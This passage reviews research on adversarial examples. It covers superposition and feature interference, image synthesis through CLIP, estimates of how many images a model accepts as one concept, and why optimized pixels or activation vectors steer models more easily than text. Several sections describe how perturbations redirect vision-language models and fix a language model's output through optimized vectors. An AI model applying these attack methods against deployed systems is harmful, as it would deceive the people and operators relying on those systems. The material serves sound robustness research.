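fⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (fᵢ · fⱼ),

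where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the correct reading and the sum is interference.

Suppose the harbor feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 200 others, such as fur, brick and snow. An ordinary picture contains only a few of these at a time. Four of them at strength 1 would add 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 to the harbor reading, which the network can remove by subtracting 0.2 and treating any negative result as zero. An attacker instead raises all 200 by 0.1. Each adds only 0.005 to the harbor reading, but together they add 200 × 0.005 = 1.0. After the subtraction, the reading is 0.8, the same as for a real harbor of strength 1 with no interference. People could recognize all 200 features, and none of them needs to be evidence of a harbor.

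How much the attacker gains depends on what limits the change. If no feature may rise by more than 0.1, raising the harbor feature alone adds 0.1, while raising it together with the other 200 adds 1.1. If the limit applies to the overall length of the change, interference helps much less. Adding 1.0 then takes a length of 0.82 with the best combination, compared with 1 for the harbor feature alone. Real attackers change pixels, not features, so the mechanism matters only if a small pixel change can raise many features slightly at once. That seems plausible with 150,528 values to adjust, but the example does not prove it.

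### Toy networks with known features

In toy networks, researchers choose the features and can measure every overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this line of work to a 2022 report by Elhage and colleagues. As superposition developed in that report's toy networks, their vulnerability to adversarial attacks more than tripled.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then recover them. A network can store more features this way if each is usually absent, so they increased superposition by making the features rarer. The attacker could make a change one tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 for one type of attack. Adversarial training lowered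 the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, features overlapped about twice as much in an ordinary network as in a robust one.

Vulnerability depended on more than the number of features. It dipped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the robust networks often resisted attacks better than expected from their feature count. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are easier to exploit than others.

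Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out how the arrangement of features shapes an attack. Each input in their task lists evidence for k classes, and the right answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network compresses the input into m numbers, usually fewer than k, and computes a score for each class. Adding up the evidence gives the right answer, so the researchers could tell whether an attack had caused an error or changed the correct class.

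If E is the matrix that compresses the input, and the network reads the source and target classes along the directions w_s and w_t, the most effective perturbation of a given length is proportional to

Eᵀ(w_t − w_s).

In these networks, the attack therefore changes the evidence for a third class in proportion to that class's overlap with w_t − w_s. For example, if w_s = (1, 0) and w_t = (0, 1), a third class with direction (1, 1)/√2 has zero overlap, so the attack does not change its evidence. If the third class's direction is instead (1, −1)/√2, the overlap is −√2, and the attacker gains by lowering the evidence for that class, even though this does not affect whether the source or the target has more evidence. Perturbations from an ordinary gradient search closely matched the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97.

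The errors disappeared when there was no superposition. When m equaled k, the network gave each class a direction at right angles to the rest, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When the researchers kept m at 2 and raised the number of classes from two to eight, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% to 11.1%. The researchers had put every feature into these networks themselves, so alien features cannot explain the errors.

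The toy networks also weaken the argument that adversarial attacks are not artifacts because they transfer between networks. When inputs were uncorrelated, interference differed between networks trained from different random seeds, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The rate rose to 33% when inputs came in correlated pairs, and to 98% when correlations linked all the classes in a ring. Stevinson and colleagues explain that features that often occur together take up directions that interfere little, so strong correlations leave few possible arrangements. Features of real photographs are also correlated; boats, for example, tend to appear with water. Interference could therefore transfer between networks trained on similar photographs, as shared non-robust features would. It is less clear how closely real correlations determine the arrangement.

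### From toy networks to image classifiers

Nobody knows the full list of features in a trained image classifier, so Stevinson and colleagues instead used the directions that the last layer uses to score each class. They placed a narrow layer of m numbers just before the last layer, then checked whether the overlaps between these directions predicted how an attack changed the scores of uninvolved classes. For example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89 for m = 2 and 0.16 for m = 10. Some of this is inevitable, because a layer of two numbers can hardly change one of ten scores without changing others. But the correlation also rose in networks without a narrow layer when a stronger penalty on large weights made them use fewer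 dimensions.

One result from Stevinson and colleagues counts against superposition as the main cause. Widening the layer from 2 to 10 numbers cut the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12, yet accuracy under attack at a budget of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. They take this small change as evidence that the vulnerability does not come from a general lack of capacity. It also suggests that overlap in the last layer affected the form of the attacks far more than their success. Earlier layers could still have had their own interference.

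Their account of transfer is also incomplete. When they started from a network pretrained on millions of images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%, and the arrangement of the ten classes varied randomly between training runs. If transfer depended only on that arrangement, attacks should transfer poorly between networks trained this way.

To study earlier layers, researchers use sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Gorton and Lewis trained them on versions of the ResNet18 classifier with different amounts of adversarial training. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reproduced the activity of the more robust versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In the classifier's last stage, a multi-step attack raised the average number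 of active features from 126 to 351, which is consistent with an attacker raising many features slightly. A weaker, single-step attack raised it only to 128.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured superposition differently and got a different answer. If pᵢ is feature i's share of all the activity in a sparse autoencoder, their effective number of features is

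F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

F is 4 when four features are equally active and close to 1 when one of them accounts for nearly all the activity. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition. Adversarial training sometimes raised F while making the network more robust, mostly on simple tasks where the network had spare capacity. On harder tasks or in smaller networks, F fell. If a network can become more robust while F rises, either superposition is not the whole cause of vulnerability or F is a poor measure of harmful overlap.

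That is quite possible, because F counts active features and ignores the angles between them. Shi and colleagues also point out that other changes in a robust network could make its activity easier to reconstruct, so Gorton and Lewis's measure is uncertain as well. They conclude that controlled examples connect shared directions with vulnerability, but that it is still unclear how common or necessary the mechanism is in deep networks. Even a clear drop in the number of features after adversarial training would fit both readings, since the lost features could have been alien.

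Stevinson and colleagues write that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that they have not shown it to be necessary, and that other weaknesses may matter more in networks with enough capacity. Gorton and Lewis go further and consider superposition a possible primary cause. They suggest that it also explains why networks learned from relabeled pictures in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, because the perturbations would combine features that are useful elsewhere. This explanation also requires pictures of real frogs to have more of the features that a "frog" perturbation raises, and arbitrary overlaps between features would not guarantee that.

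There is little evidence on the encoders that attackers of commercial models use as surrogates. In a preliminary test, Stevinson and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder with 49,152 features to layers of 768 numbers in a CLIP encoder. When they replaced one layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the attack still mostly worked. Accuracy on attacked images rose from 0% to at most 2% at three earlier layers and to 11% at the last. The attack therefore works largely through directions that the autoencoder can represent. This would be expected if perturbations combine features that also occur in ordinary pictures, but the autoencoder's features may well include some that people do not use.

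### Recognizable pictures from the same kind of search

Many perturbations may look like noise because of how the optimizer searches. If it starts with a blank image and adjusts the pixels to raise the image's CLIP similarity to "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland", the score climbs quickly but the result looks like noise. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, changed how the optimizer builds the image and obtained recognizable volcanoes from the same kind of encoder, without any training.

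Their method writes the image as

I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ resize(P_r)),

where each P_r is a grid of r by r pixels, enlarged to 224 by 224, and the grids range from a single pixel to full size. The function tanh keeps every value of I between 0 and 1. The optimizer adjusts all the grids at once. At each step, it makes 32 copies of the image, shifts each by up to 56 pixels, adds random noise, and averages the gradients over the copies and three CLIP encoders. A hundred steps are enough.

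The coarse grids make larger structures easier to reach. One value in a 7 by 7 grid controls a block of roughly 32 by 32 pixels in the image, so its gradient is approximately the sum of 1,024 pixel gradients. If these alternate in sign, as in a noise pattern, they mostly cancel. If they agree, as they might in a patch of sky, they add up and the whole block changes quickly. The method still allows noise, because the full-size grid can produce any noise pattern by itself.

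When Fort and Whitaker optimized the pixels directly, the result looked like noise. Adding the shifts, the random noise and the extra encoders produced some structure but no coherent picture. Only the full method produced a natural-looking picture. M-Attack's random crops and multiple surrogates resemble those additions, which may be why its perturbations contain fragments of the target more often than clear pictures of it.

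The method can also start from an image's embedding instead of a text's. CLIP compresses the 150,528 numbers of a picture into 512, yet the reconstructions kept the main objects, the layout and much of the style. Fort and Whitaker often had to steer the results by lowering their similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", because images with the requested words written in them would otherwise score well. Some CLIP encoders also produced poor pictures for no obvious reason.

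Fort and Whitaker suggest that adversarial examples may be "a symptom of optimization that ignores natural image structure" rather than a basic limitation of the networks. On this view, CLIP has a usable representation of what a volcano looks like, but an unconstrained search doesn't find it.

### Text and images from the first layer

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, applied the method to a complete vision-language model, Gemma 3. They took the vector that a word such as "Jupiter" produces at a given layer of the language model and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words. They then optimized an image until its patches produced a similar vector at the same layer, and asked GPT-5 what the image showed. They did this for more than 100 concepts at seven layers.

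When GPT-5 knew the category, it recognized more than half of the animals made from layer 1, about half of the activities and about 70% of the seasons. The figure for seasons is less impressive because there are only four to choose from. Without the category, GPT-5 reliably recognized only the animals, about 45% of the time. It recognized almost no famous people or nationalities at any layer. Wybitul and colleagues conclude that words and pictures align much earlier in the language model than previous work had suggested. But layer 1 comes after the vision encoder, so the result fits Lee and colleagues' finding that most recognition is complete before the language model begins.

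Recognition by GPT-5 is also weak evidence of humanlike content. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that people would not easily recognize many of the images that GPT-5 recognized. Such an image may be another pattern that transfers between models without meaning anything to people. Some images succeeded because they contained written words, and the researchers did not count how many.

Their comparison with real photographs avoids this problem. They measured how close the vectors for "apple" and "orange" were to those of 100 photographs of each fruit and 100 images of white noise. In the early and late layers of Gemma, each word was closer to photographs of its own fruit than to those of the other. In the middle layers, roughly 15 to 22, both words were closer to white noise than to any of the photographs. The synthesized images also became unrecognizable in these layers. InternVL 3, another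 vision-language model, showed neither effect, so this may be a quirk of Gemma, but it shows that a network's vector for a word can be closer to noise than to photographs of the thing the word names.

### Having humanlike content and relying on it

Fort and Whitaker's volcano images are good evidence that CLIP contains information about what volcanoes look like to people. The grids, shifts and noise are the same for every prompt, so the plume and the slope must come from the encoder, and an encoder that had learned only alien textures could hardly produce them.

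CLIP might not rely on this information when it scores an ordinary photograph. Suppose an encoder's volcano score is 0.2 times the evidence from shape plus 0.8 times the evidence from a faint texture that people never notice. Optimizing the pixels directly would mainly add the texture. Fort and Whitaker's method, which makes fine patterns harder to build, would bring out the shape and produce a recognizable volcano. But in an ordinary photograph with both kinds of evidence at full strength, 80% of the score would come from the texture. The method would produce much the same picture if the weights were reversed.

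The preference for natural-looking images therefore comes from the method, not from CLIP's score, which noise can also raise very high. Fort and Whitaker, citing Ilyas and colleagues, write that natural images and adversarial patterns are both genuinely predictive of the embedding. An encoder could thus have a humanlike idea of a volcano and still give high scores to many images that do not fit it. Direct optimization consistently ends in noise, which suggests that such images far outnumber the recognizable ones.

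## How many images a model accepts as one concept

In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues tried to estimate how many images a network accepts as examples of one concept. They call the set of these images the network's perceptual manifold for the concept. For a classifier, the set for "cat" contains every possible image that the network labels "cat" with a probability above some threshold. For CLIP, it contains every possible image whose embedding is similar enough to a caption's embedding.

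Salvatore and colleagues found that the set of images a network accepts as one concept extends in nearly every direction of the input space, whereas photographs of one kind of thing vary mainly in ten or twenty directions. They conclude that machines and people are exponentially misaligned, meaning that a network accepts as cats exponentially many images that a person would not. They also see this as the origin of adversarial examples, because a picture of anything else must lie close to a "cat" region that fills so much of the space.

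### Sampling the region from noise

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Salvatore and colleagues start with random noise, drawing each number between 0 and 1. They then adjust the numbers along the gradient until the network assigns high confidence to a chosen class, such as cat. They repeat this up to a million times to collect a large sample of images that the network classifies as cats.

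To measure how many directions the samples vary in, they use the participation ratio. If λᵢ is the variance of the samples along direction i (an eigenvalue of their covariance matrix), then

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

Samples that vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others have a participation ratio of 3. If the three variances are 8, 1 and 1, the ratio is 100/66, or about 1.5, because one direction has most of the variance.

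| Network | Numbers per image | PR of the network's samples | PR of photographs of one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the participation ratio depends heavily on the number of samples. The ratio was still rising at the largest sample size for ResNet-50 and CLIP, so Salvatore and colleagues treat those figures as lower bounds. The samples from all three networks look like noise to people.

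### From dimension to distance

To explain why a high dimension should make a network vulnerable, Salvatore and colleagues use a simplified model. They treat the region as a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D, and ask how far a random image is from it. The expected squared distance is approximately

(D − d)/6 + (max{0, √(d/6) − R})²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The first term covers the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. Each adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1.

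For a CIFAR-10 picture with d = 20, the first term is 3,052/6, or about 509, and the second is at most 20/6, or about 3. An attacker who spread the change evenly would have to shift every pixel value by about 104 out of 255, which would destroy the picture.

When d = 3,072, the first term disappears and the distance depends on R. If R is at least √(3,072/6), or about 22.6, the squared distance is zero. If R is 1, the squared distance is about 468, almost as much as for the 20-dimensional ellipsoid. A narrow region can therefore extend in every direction and still be far from most images.

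The regions of real networks seem to lie close to random noise. Salvatore and colleagues measured how far the search moved the noise to reach each region. The squared distance was about 600 for the regions with the lowest dimension and fell toward zero as the dimension rose. The true distances may be shorter, because the search might not find the nearest point.

Adversarial attacks start from photographs, however, and the region near photographs might be different. Salvatore and colleagues checked this for the class "truck" by starting the search from photographs of other things. The distances were slightly shorter than from noise and varied similarly between networks. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) started from 100 CIFAR-10 pictures. For each picture, they looked for the nearest point where the classifier changed its answer,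 then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on. The boundary stayed close in all of the first 50 directions and in the directions between them. This confirms that errors occupy whole regions near ordinary photographs, although 50 directions are far fewer than 3,060.

### Eighteen networks

If a large region causes the vulnerability, more robust networks should have smaller regions. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers by the share of images they still classify correctly under attack. This share ranged from 0% for the standard network to about 71%. As robustness rose, the average participation ratio fell, reaching about 250 for the most robust networks, and the distance from noise increased. They found the same pattern among ImageNet classifiers.

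Salvatore and colleagues argue that non-robust features alone cannot explain this, because robust networks compress the entire region instead of just ignoring certain features. That doesn't seem decisive, because a network would also accept fewer noise images if it stopped responding to thousands of fragile patterns or had less interference between overlapping features.

A few regions of the most robust networks contained images that people can recognize. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, random samples for horse, dog and deer looked like those animals, with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. A network with 60% robust accuracy produced a recognizable dog and horse, with ratios around 300. A third, with 43%, produced only noise, and its ratios ran from about 1,400 to 3,000. The few recognizable samples appeared only where the dimension was low. Even in the most robust networks,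 the main directions in which samples varied matched those of photographs only slightly better than chance.

*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper with two of the same researchers, found the opposite link between dimension and a different kind of robustness. The researchers let an optimizer change a photograph only within a random flat slice of the input space, and looked for the slice with the fewest dimensions in which it could reach a chosen class. In three dimensions, a random plane usually meets a given line, while a random line usually misses it. Similarly, if a slice needs d dimensions to reliably meet the region of images assigned to a class, that region has about D − d dimensions, where D is the dimension of the input space. For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, this again gave more than 3,000 of 3,072 dimensions.

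But networks with higher-dimensional regions were more accurate and coped better with random noise and other corruptions. These findings may be compatible with the later ones. A network needs a wide "cat" region around photographs of cats to tolerate noise, and it needs to keep that region away from photographs of dogs to resist attacks. The dimension of the whole region doesn't measure these two properties separately. Still, the results show that a lower dimension doesn't always mean a better network.

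### How much the starting noise contributes

The search itself may account for much of the measured dimension. Pure noise varies equally in every direction, and N noise images have a participation ratio of about D/(1 + D/N). For a million CIFAR-sized images this is about 3,063, almost exactly what Salvatore and colleagues report for the standard network. The search apparently changed the noise so little that the resulting images kept nearly all of the noise's variation.

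This still shows that almost any noise image lies close to one that the network calls a cat. But the short distance from noise shows largely the same thing, so the method itself partly produces the correlation between dimension and distance. The measured dimension also depends on the starting images. Images of a single color vary only in their red, green and blue values, so their participation ratio is at most 3. If a search from such images also changed them very little, the same network could appear to have a very low-dimensional concept of a cat.

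Fort and colleagues' slices avoid most of this problem because they start from photographs and do not use the participation ratio. The finding that the regions extend in nearly all directions is therefore probably right, but the participation ratio is a less reliable measure of their size.

### What people would accept

Salvatore and colleagues measured human concepts using photographs of each class, but people would also accept many other images as cats, including cartoons, sketches and noisy photographs. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) had five observers sort photographs, each shown for a fifth of a second, into 16 categories. With random noise of width 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, their accuracy fell only from 80.5% to 75.1%. At a width of 0.35 it was still 45.6%, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

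In a strict sense, the set of images that people accept as one concept also has full dimension. If someone clearly sees a cat in a photograph, a small enough change to the pixels in any direction will not stop them from seeing it. The same is true of any network whose confidence changes smoothly, so full dimension in this sense cannot distinguish machines from people.

The participation ratio is less sensitive to faint noise. Suppose photographs of cats vary equally in ten directions, and each pixel value has a standard deviation of 0.25. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to all 3,072 values raises the ratio only from 10 to about 13. Faint noise therefore doesn't close the gap that Salvatore and colleagues found.

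Stronger noise considerably narrows the gap between people and the most robust networks. If each photograph is shrunk to a quarter of the frame and full-strength noise fills the rest, the ratio rises to about 230, close to that of those networks. If the photograph also has half its usual contrast, the ratio is about 1,370. People would probably still recognize many of these cats, at least in larger pictures. The result for people thus depends on which acceptable images one samples, and ordinary photographs give an especially low number.

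Even the figure for photographs differs between papers. Fort and colleagues reported a participation ratio of about 260 for CIFAR-10 classes, which would make the most robust networks look fully aligned with natural images. But they also found that about 98 directions account for 90% of the variance, and the ratio could then be at most 98/0.9², or about 121, by the formula above. They probably calculated something slightly different, so the later figure of 10 is more credible.

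The claim of exponential size also depends on volume, which Salvatore and colleagues did not measure directly. They reason that volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. But a box a tenth as wide as the space in each of its 3,072 directions has full dimension and fills only 10⁻³⁰⁷² of the space. A region could also pass close to every image while filling very little of the space, like thin wires strung through a room. The networks' regions may well be enormous, but their dimension and their distance from noise don't prove it.

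### Noise images as evidence about concepts

Despite these problems, machines and people do seem to differ in how they treat noise. A tiny change to almost any noise image can make a standard network classify it as a cat, but people would not see a cat in the result. People do sometimes see things in noise. In the experiments of *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, observers shown pure white noise firmly believed that they saw the letter S or a smile on a face. But nothing suggests that a tiny change to any noise image would have the same effect on them.

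It is less clear that this difference concerns the concept of a cat. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, point out that training teaches a classifier to tell kinds of objects apart, but not necessarily to tell objects from arbitrary non-objects. A confident answer to noise is a mistake, but only indirect evidence about where the network draws the line between a cat and a dog. Reznik and colleagues therefore tested robust classifiers on images that people can recognize, and still found large disagreements.

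The threshold makes CLIP's results even harder to interpret. Salvatore and colleagues required a cosine similarity of 0.6, about twice that between a natural photograph and a matching caption. An ordinary photograph of a bedroom is therefore outside CLIP's perceptual manifold for "a photo of a bedroom", and the two sets being compared hardly overlap, if at all.

A high threshold does have the advantage of showing that the noise images match the caption better than real photographs do, while a lower one would only add more images. Salvatore and colleagues likewise chose a threshold of 80% for ImageNet classifiers, which is above the usual confidence of robust networks in photographs they classify correctly. But for CLIP, a high threshold may also select for unnatural images. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) attributes the low scores of natural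 photographs to a misalignment between CLIP's image and text embeddings, known as the modality gap. The paper hypothesizes that only images unlike natural ones can score higher. If so, a threshold of 0.6 restricts the sample to kinds of images that almost never appeared in CLIP's training data.

Salvatore and colleagues also tried a meaningless caption, "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". CLIP's region for it had about the same dimension as its regions for real descriptions, and the samples also looked like noise. CLIP presumably has no concept for this string, so the dimension cannot measure how CLIP represents bedrooms in particular. It more likely reflects how easily an optimizer can move noise toward any given embedding.

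A fairer comparison would use the same method to sample the images that people accept and the images that a network accepts. Researchers cannot compute gradients for people, but they can study people's metamers, which are physically different images that a person or a model processes as equivalent. *MAME* presents a method that uses people's responses to guide the search for such images. If researchers started both searches from the same noise and found that images had to change far more before people accepted them than before the network did, they would have a direct measure of the gap that Salvatore and colleagues infer.

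## Continuous pixels and discrete text

Optimized images control a model's output much more easily than optimized text does. In an early comparison, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues could steer models with images, while the text methods of the time mostly failed. Pixels give an optimizer far more freedom than words do, which could explain the difference by itself, so the result does not establish that models understand words better than images. Carlini and colleagues also found that the text methods missed even inputs that were known to work, so they expected better search methods to narrow the gap.

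### Counting the choices

An attacker can change a pixel in small steps, such as moving a red value from 120 to 121, and the gradient predicts the effect of such a step fairly well. With text, a language model turns each token into a vector, and the gradient shows which direction to move that vector, but the attacker can only switch to the vector of another token. That vector may be too far away for the gradient's prediction to hold. Many text attacks therefore use the gradient only to shortlist replacements, then test them. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) notes that a prompt made of real words is a restricted case of a prompt made of freely chosen vectors, so it can never do more than the best choice of vectors.

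An image also has many more values to adjust. At a budget of 8/255, each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224-pixel picture can take up to 17 levels, from eight steps down to eight steps up. A bit is one yes-or-no choice, so the picture offers about

150,528 × log₂ 17 ≈ 615,000 bits.

Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 offer

20 × log₂ 128,000 ≈ 340 bits,

or about 1,800 times less. Even at 1/255, the budget at which TokRA redirected many videos, a picture of this size still offers about 239,000 bits.

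These figures count only the attacker's possible choices, and many different pixel patterns probably have the same effect on an encoder. An attacker could also get as many bits as the picture offers from a text of about 36,000 tokens, the length of a short book. But the attacker would have to find the right text by swapping tokens, and any reader would notice 36,000 tokens of gibberish, while the changes to the picture are easy to overlook.

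### What one token's activations can control

Giving an attacker continuous control over a language model is one way to separate the effect of the input from that of the model. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) did this by changing the activations, the vectors into which the model converts its input tokens. Fort took a random context, chose a random sequence of t tokens as the target, and used 300 gradient steps to adjust the vectors of the first a tokens. The attack succeeded if the model continued the context with exactly the target sequence. The targets were meaningless strings that the model would almost never have produced otherwise.

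Fort measured the target length at which the success rate fell to 50%, and found that it followed a simple law:

t_max = κfa/n.

Here f is the fraction of each vector's numbers that the attacker may change, and n is the number of contexts in which the same perturbation must work, each with its own target. The constant κ, which differs between models, is the number of output tokens that one token's activations can fix. For the language model Pythia-1.4B, κ was about 128. Controlling the activations of two tokens would fix about 256 output tokens, and controlling half the numbers for one token would fix about 64.

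The altered vectors also affected output far from them in the text. On the smallest Pythia model, placing up to 100 random tokens between the altered vectors and the target made no visible difference. With 2,000 tokens in between, one vector still determined about eight output tokens.

Fort then compared the number of bits the attacker controls with the number of output bits they determine. In Pythia-1.4B, one vector consists of 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits. It determines 128 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, or about 2,000 bits. The attacker therefore needs about 16 bits of input for each bit of output.

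| Model | Numbers per vector | Output tokens fixed by one vector (κ) | Input bits per output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78 | 26.8 |

Within the Pythia family, the last column stays between 15 and 25, even though the largest model has 40 times as many parameters as the smallest. Fort takes this as evidence that adversarial vulnerability comes from the attacker controlling a space with many more dimensions than the output space. The law is only approximate, since Phi-1's vectors are the same size as Pythia-1.4B's but each determines only a third as many tokens.

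Fort also attacked Pythia-70M by replacing whole tokens, trying every token in the vocabulary at one position after another. The attacker needed about eight input tokens to control one output token. Changing one token's activations was thus about 200 times as powerful as replacing the token, but the activations also contain about 500 times as many bits, so each bit had a similar effect in both attacks. The token attack needed 8.3 bits of input for each bit of output, and the activation attack needed 21.7. Fort finds it unsurprising that tokens were somewhat more effective per bit, since the model was trained to receive tokens.

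This comparison comes from one very small model, and the exact ratio depends on how one counts. Fort suspects that the model doesn't use the full 16 bits of each number. If it used only about six bits, the two attacks would be equally efficient.

A bigger problem for applying the result to images is that Fort set no limit on the size of the perturbation. Setting a vector freely is much like replacing the whole picture, which should change the description. Adversarial images are surprising because the change is small. Fort's law shows how much output an attacker can control through a continuous input, but not how small the change to that input can be.

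### Later tests on language models

Newer models allow more control through a single vector. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) placed one adjustable vector in front of a text and optimized it until the model predicted at least 99% of the tokens correctly. With random words, one vector was enough for 139 tokens on Pythia-1.4B, close to Fort's 128, and for 792 on Llama-3.1-8B. With passages from books, which a model can partly predict without the vector, Llama-3.1-8B reached 1,568 tokens.

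The number of tokens also grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, as Fort's law predicts. But Llama-3.2-1B reached 316 random-word tokens, more than twice as many as Pythia-1.4B, even though the two models' vectors are the same size. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that the quality of a model's training affects how much of a vector's capacity it can use.

The 99% criterion misses some failures because the researchers gave the model the correct preceding tokens at every step. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that the remaining errors were concentrated in the first two tokens, and that one early mistake could make everything the model wrote afterward wrong. They therefore lengthened the target one token at a time and required the model to reproduce all of it without being given the correct preceding tokens. One vector was still enough for Llama-3.1-8B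 to reproduce an average of 1,438 tokens of book text.

Tarasov and colleagues also cut this model down to its first few layers and briefly retrained it. A single vector then determined 97 tokens when the model had one layer, 184 with two and 400 with four. The vector was the same size each time, so the amount of control depends on the network as well as on the input.

Even an attacker who can choose any input vectors can't always make a model do what they want. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) tested a network trained to predict tosses of coins with many different biases. Optimized vectors improved its predictions for a mixture of two particular coins but could not make them optimal.

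### More pixels, discrete images and sound

If the number of adjustable values matters, the same picture should become easier to attack at higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, tested this on photographs of food and seeds and on AI-generated images. They shrank each picture to several sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels across, and trained separate classifiers for each size. They measured the average squared change per pixel value that an attacker needed to succeed on 90% of the pictures.

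For the most robust classifiers, this change was about six times smaller at 400 pixels than at 64 for food images, and more than 20 times smaller for AI-generated images. The larger images have 39 times as many values, so the change per value would have been 39 times smaller if the attacker always needed the same total squared change. The extra pixels therefore helped the attacker, but by less than a factor of 39.

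Higher resolution also gives a classifier more detail to learn from, including patterns that people may not notice. The effect was largest for the AI-generated images, where the task was to name the program that made each one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that reliance on weak cues may amplify the effect of resolution, which would also fit the alien-features reading. They leave open whether the overall trend comes from geometry, the data or the networks.

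Training can matter more than resolution for robustness. When an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one received food pictures with the same number of pixels, 400 across, fooling the adversarially trained network took a change whose squared size was 33 times larger.

Converting a picture into discrete tokens offers little protection. Some models replace each vector from the image encoder with the nearest entry in a fixed list, so that the picture becomes a sequence of tokens, like a text. Small pixel changes can still push a vector closer to a different entry, which changes the token. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) attacked several such systems through their pixels. One of them, UniTok, classified an average of 84.1% of unaltered pictures correctly across three datasets, and none under attacks of size 2/255.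 The researchers could also make a language model produce a caption they chose by altering a picture so that its tokens matched those of a target picture.

Adversarial training again helped a great deal without changing the input. It raised UniTok's accuracy at 2/255 to 65.1% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures to 77.8%.

Sound is continuous too, and systems that process speech have similar weaknesses. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) added sounds with a hundredth of the power of the speech and raised a speech recognizer's word error rate from about 2% to 35.6%. They only had to cause errors, not make the recognizer report particular words. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) presents an attack that changes the apparent meaning of speech, but its noise is about as loud as a typical café or street, so the attack is a poor parallel to a pixel change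 that people hardly notice.

### What the input channel leaves unexplained

If pictures are easier to attack than text because pixels are continuous and text is discrete, image attacks are weak evidence about visual concepts in particular. Language models also become easy to control when an attacker can adjust their vectors, and this reveals little about how well they understand ordinary words. A fair comparison between a model's visual and verbal concepts would have to give the attacker similar freedom to change images and text.

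This still wouldn't show that the visual concepts are humanlike. A model could rely on alien features in both pictures and text, with those in text harder to exploit because the text channel is narrower. Adversarial training also makes a network less vulnerable while leaving its input just as wide and continuous, so the input alone doesn't determine how vulnerable the network is.

Human vision also takes continuous input, since the light reaching the retina varies smoothly, and each eye has more than 100 million light-sensitive cells. If continuous input were enough to make a system easy to mislead, people should be easy to mislead too. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, however, because nobody can calculate gradients through a human brain, and people may have weak points that no available search can find.

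The capacity of the input also doesn't explain transfer. A network's internal layers are continuous and offer plenty of freedom, yet perturbations of those layers mostly fail on other networks. Strange text can transfer even though it offers far fewer choices. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, used two small open models to search for garbled versions of short passages that the models could still translate back. When they asked other models questions about the garbled passages, GPT-4o answered 88% correctly, compared with 98% for the original passages and 61% for passages with shuffled words and inserted symbols. On simple arithmetic problems, the figures were 53%, 95% and 25%.

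The garbled passages look like broken computer code but still contain pieces of the original words and numbers. Some image perturbations similarly show traces of the target, and attackers also tend to optimize these perturbations against several models.

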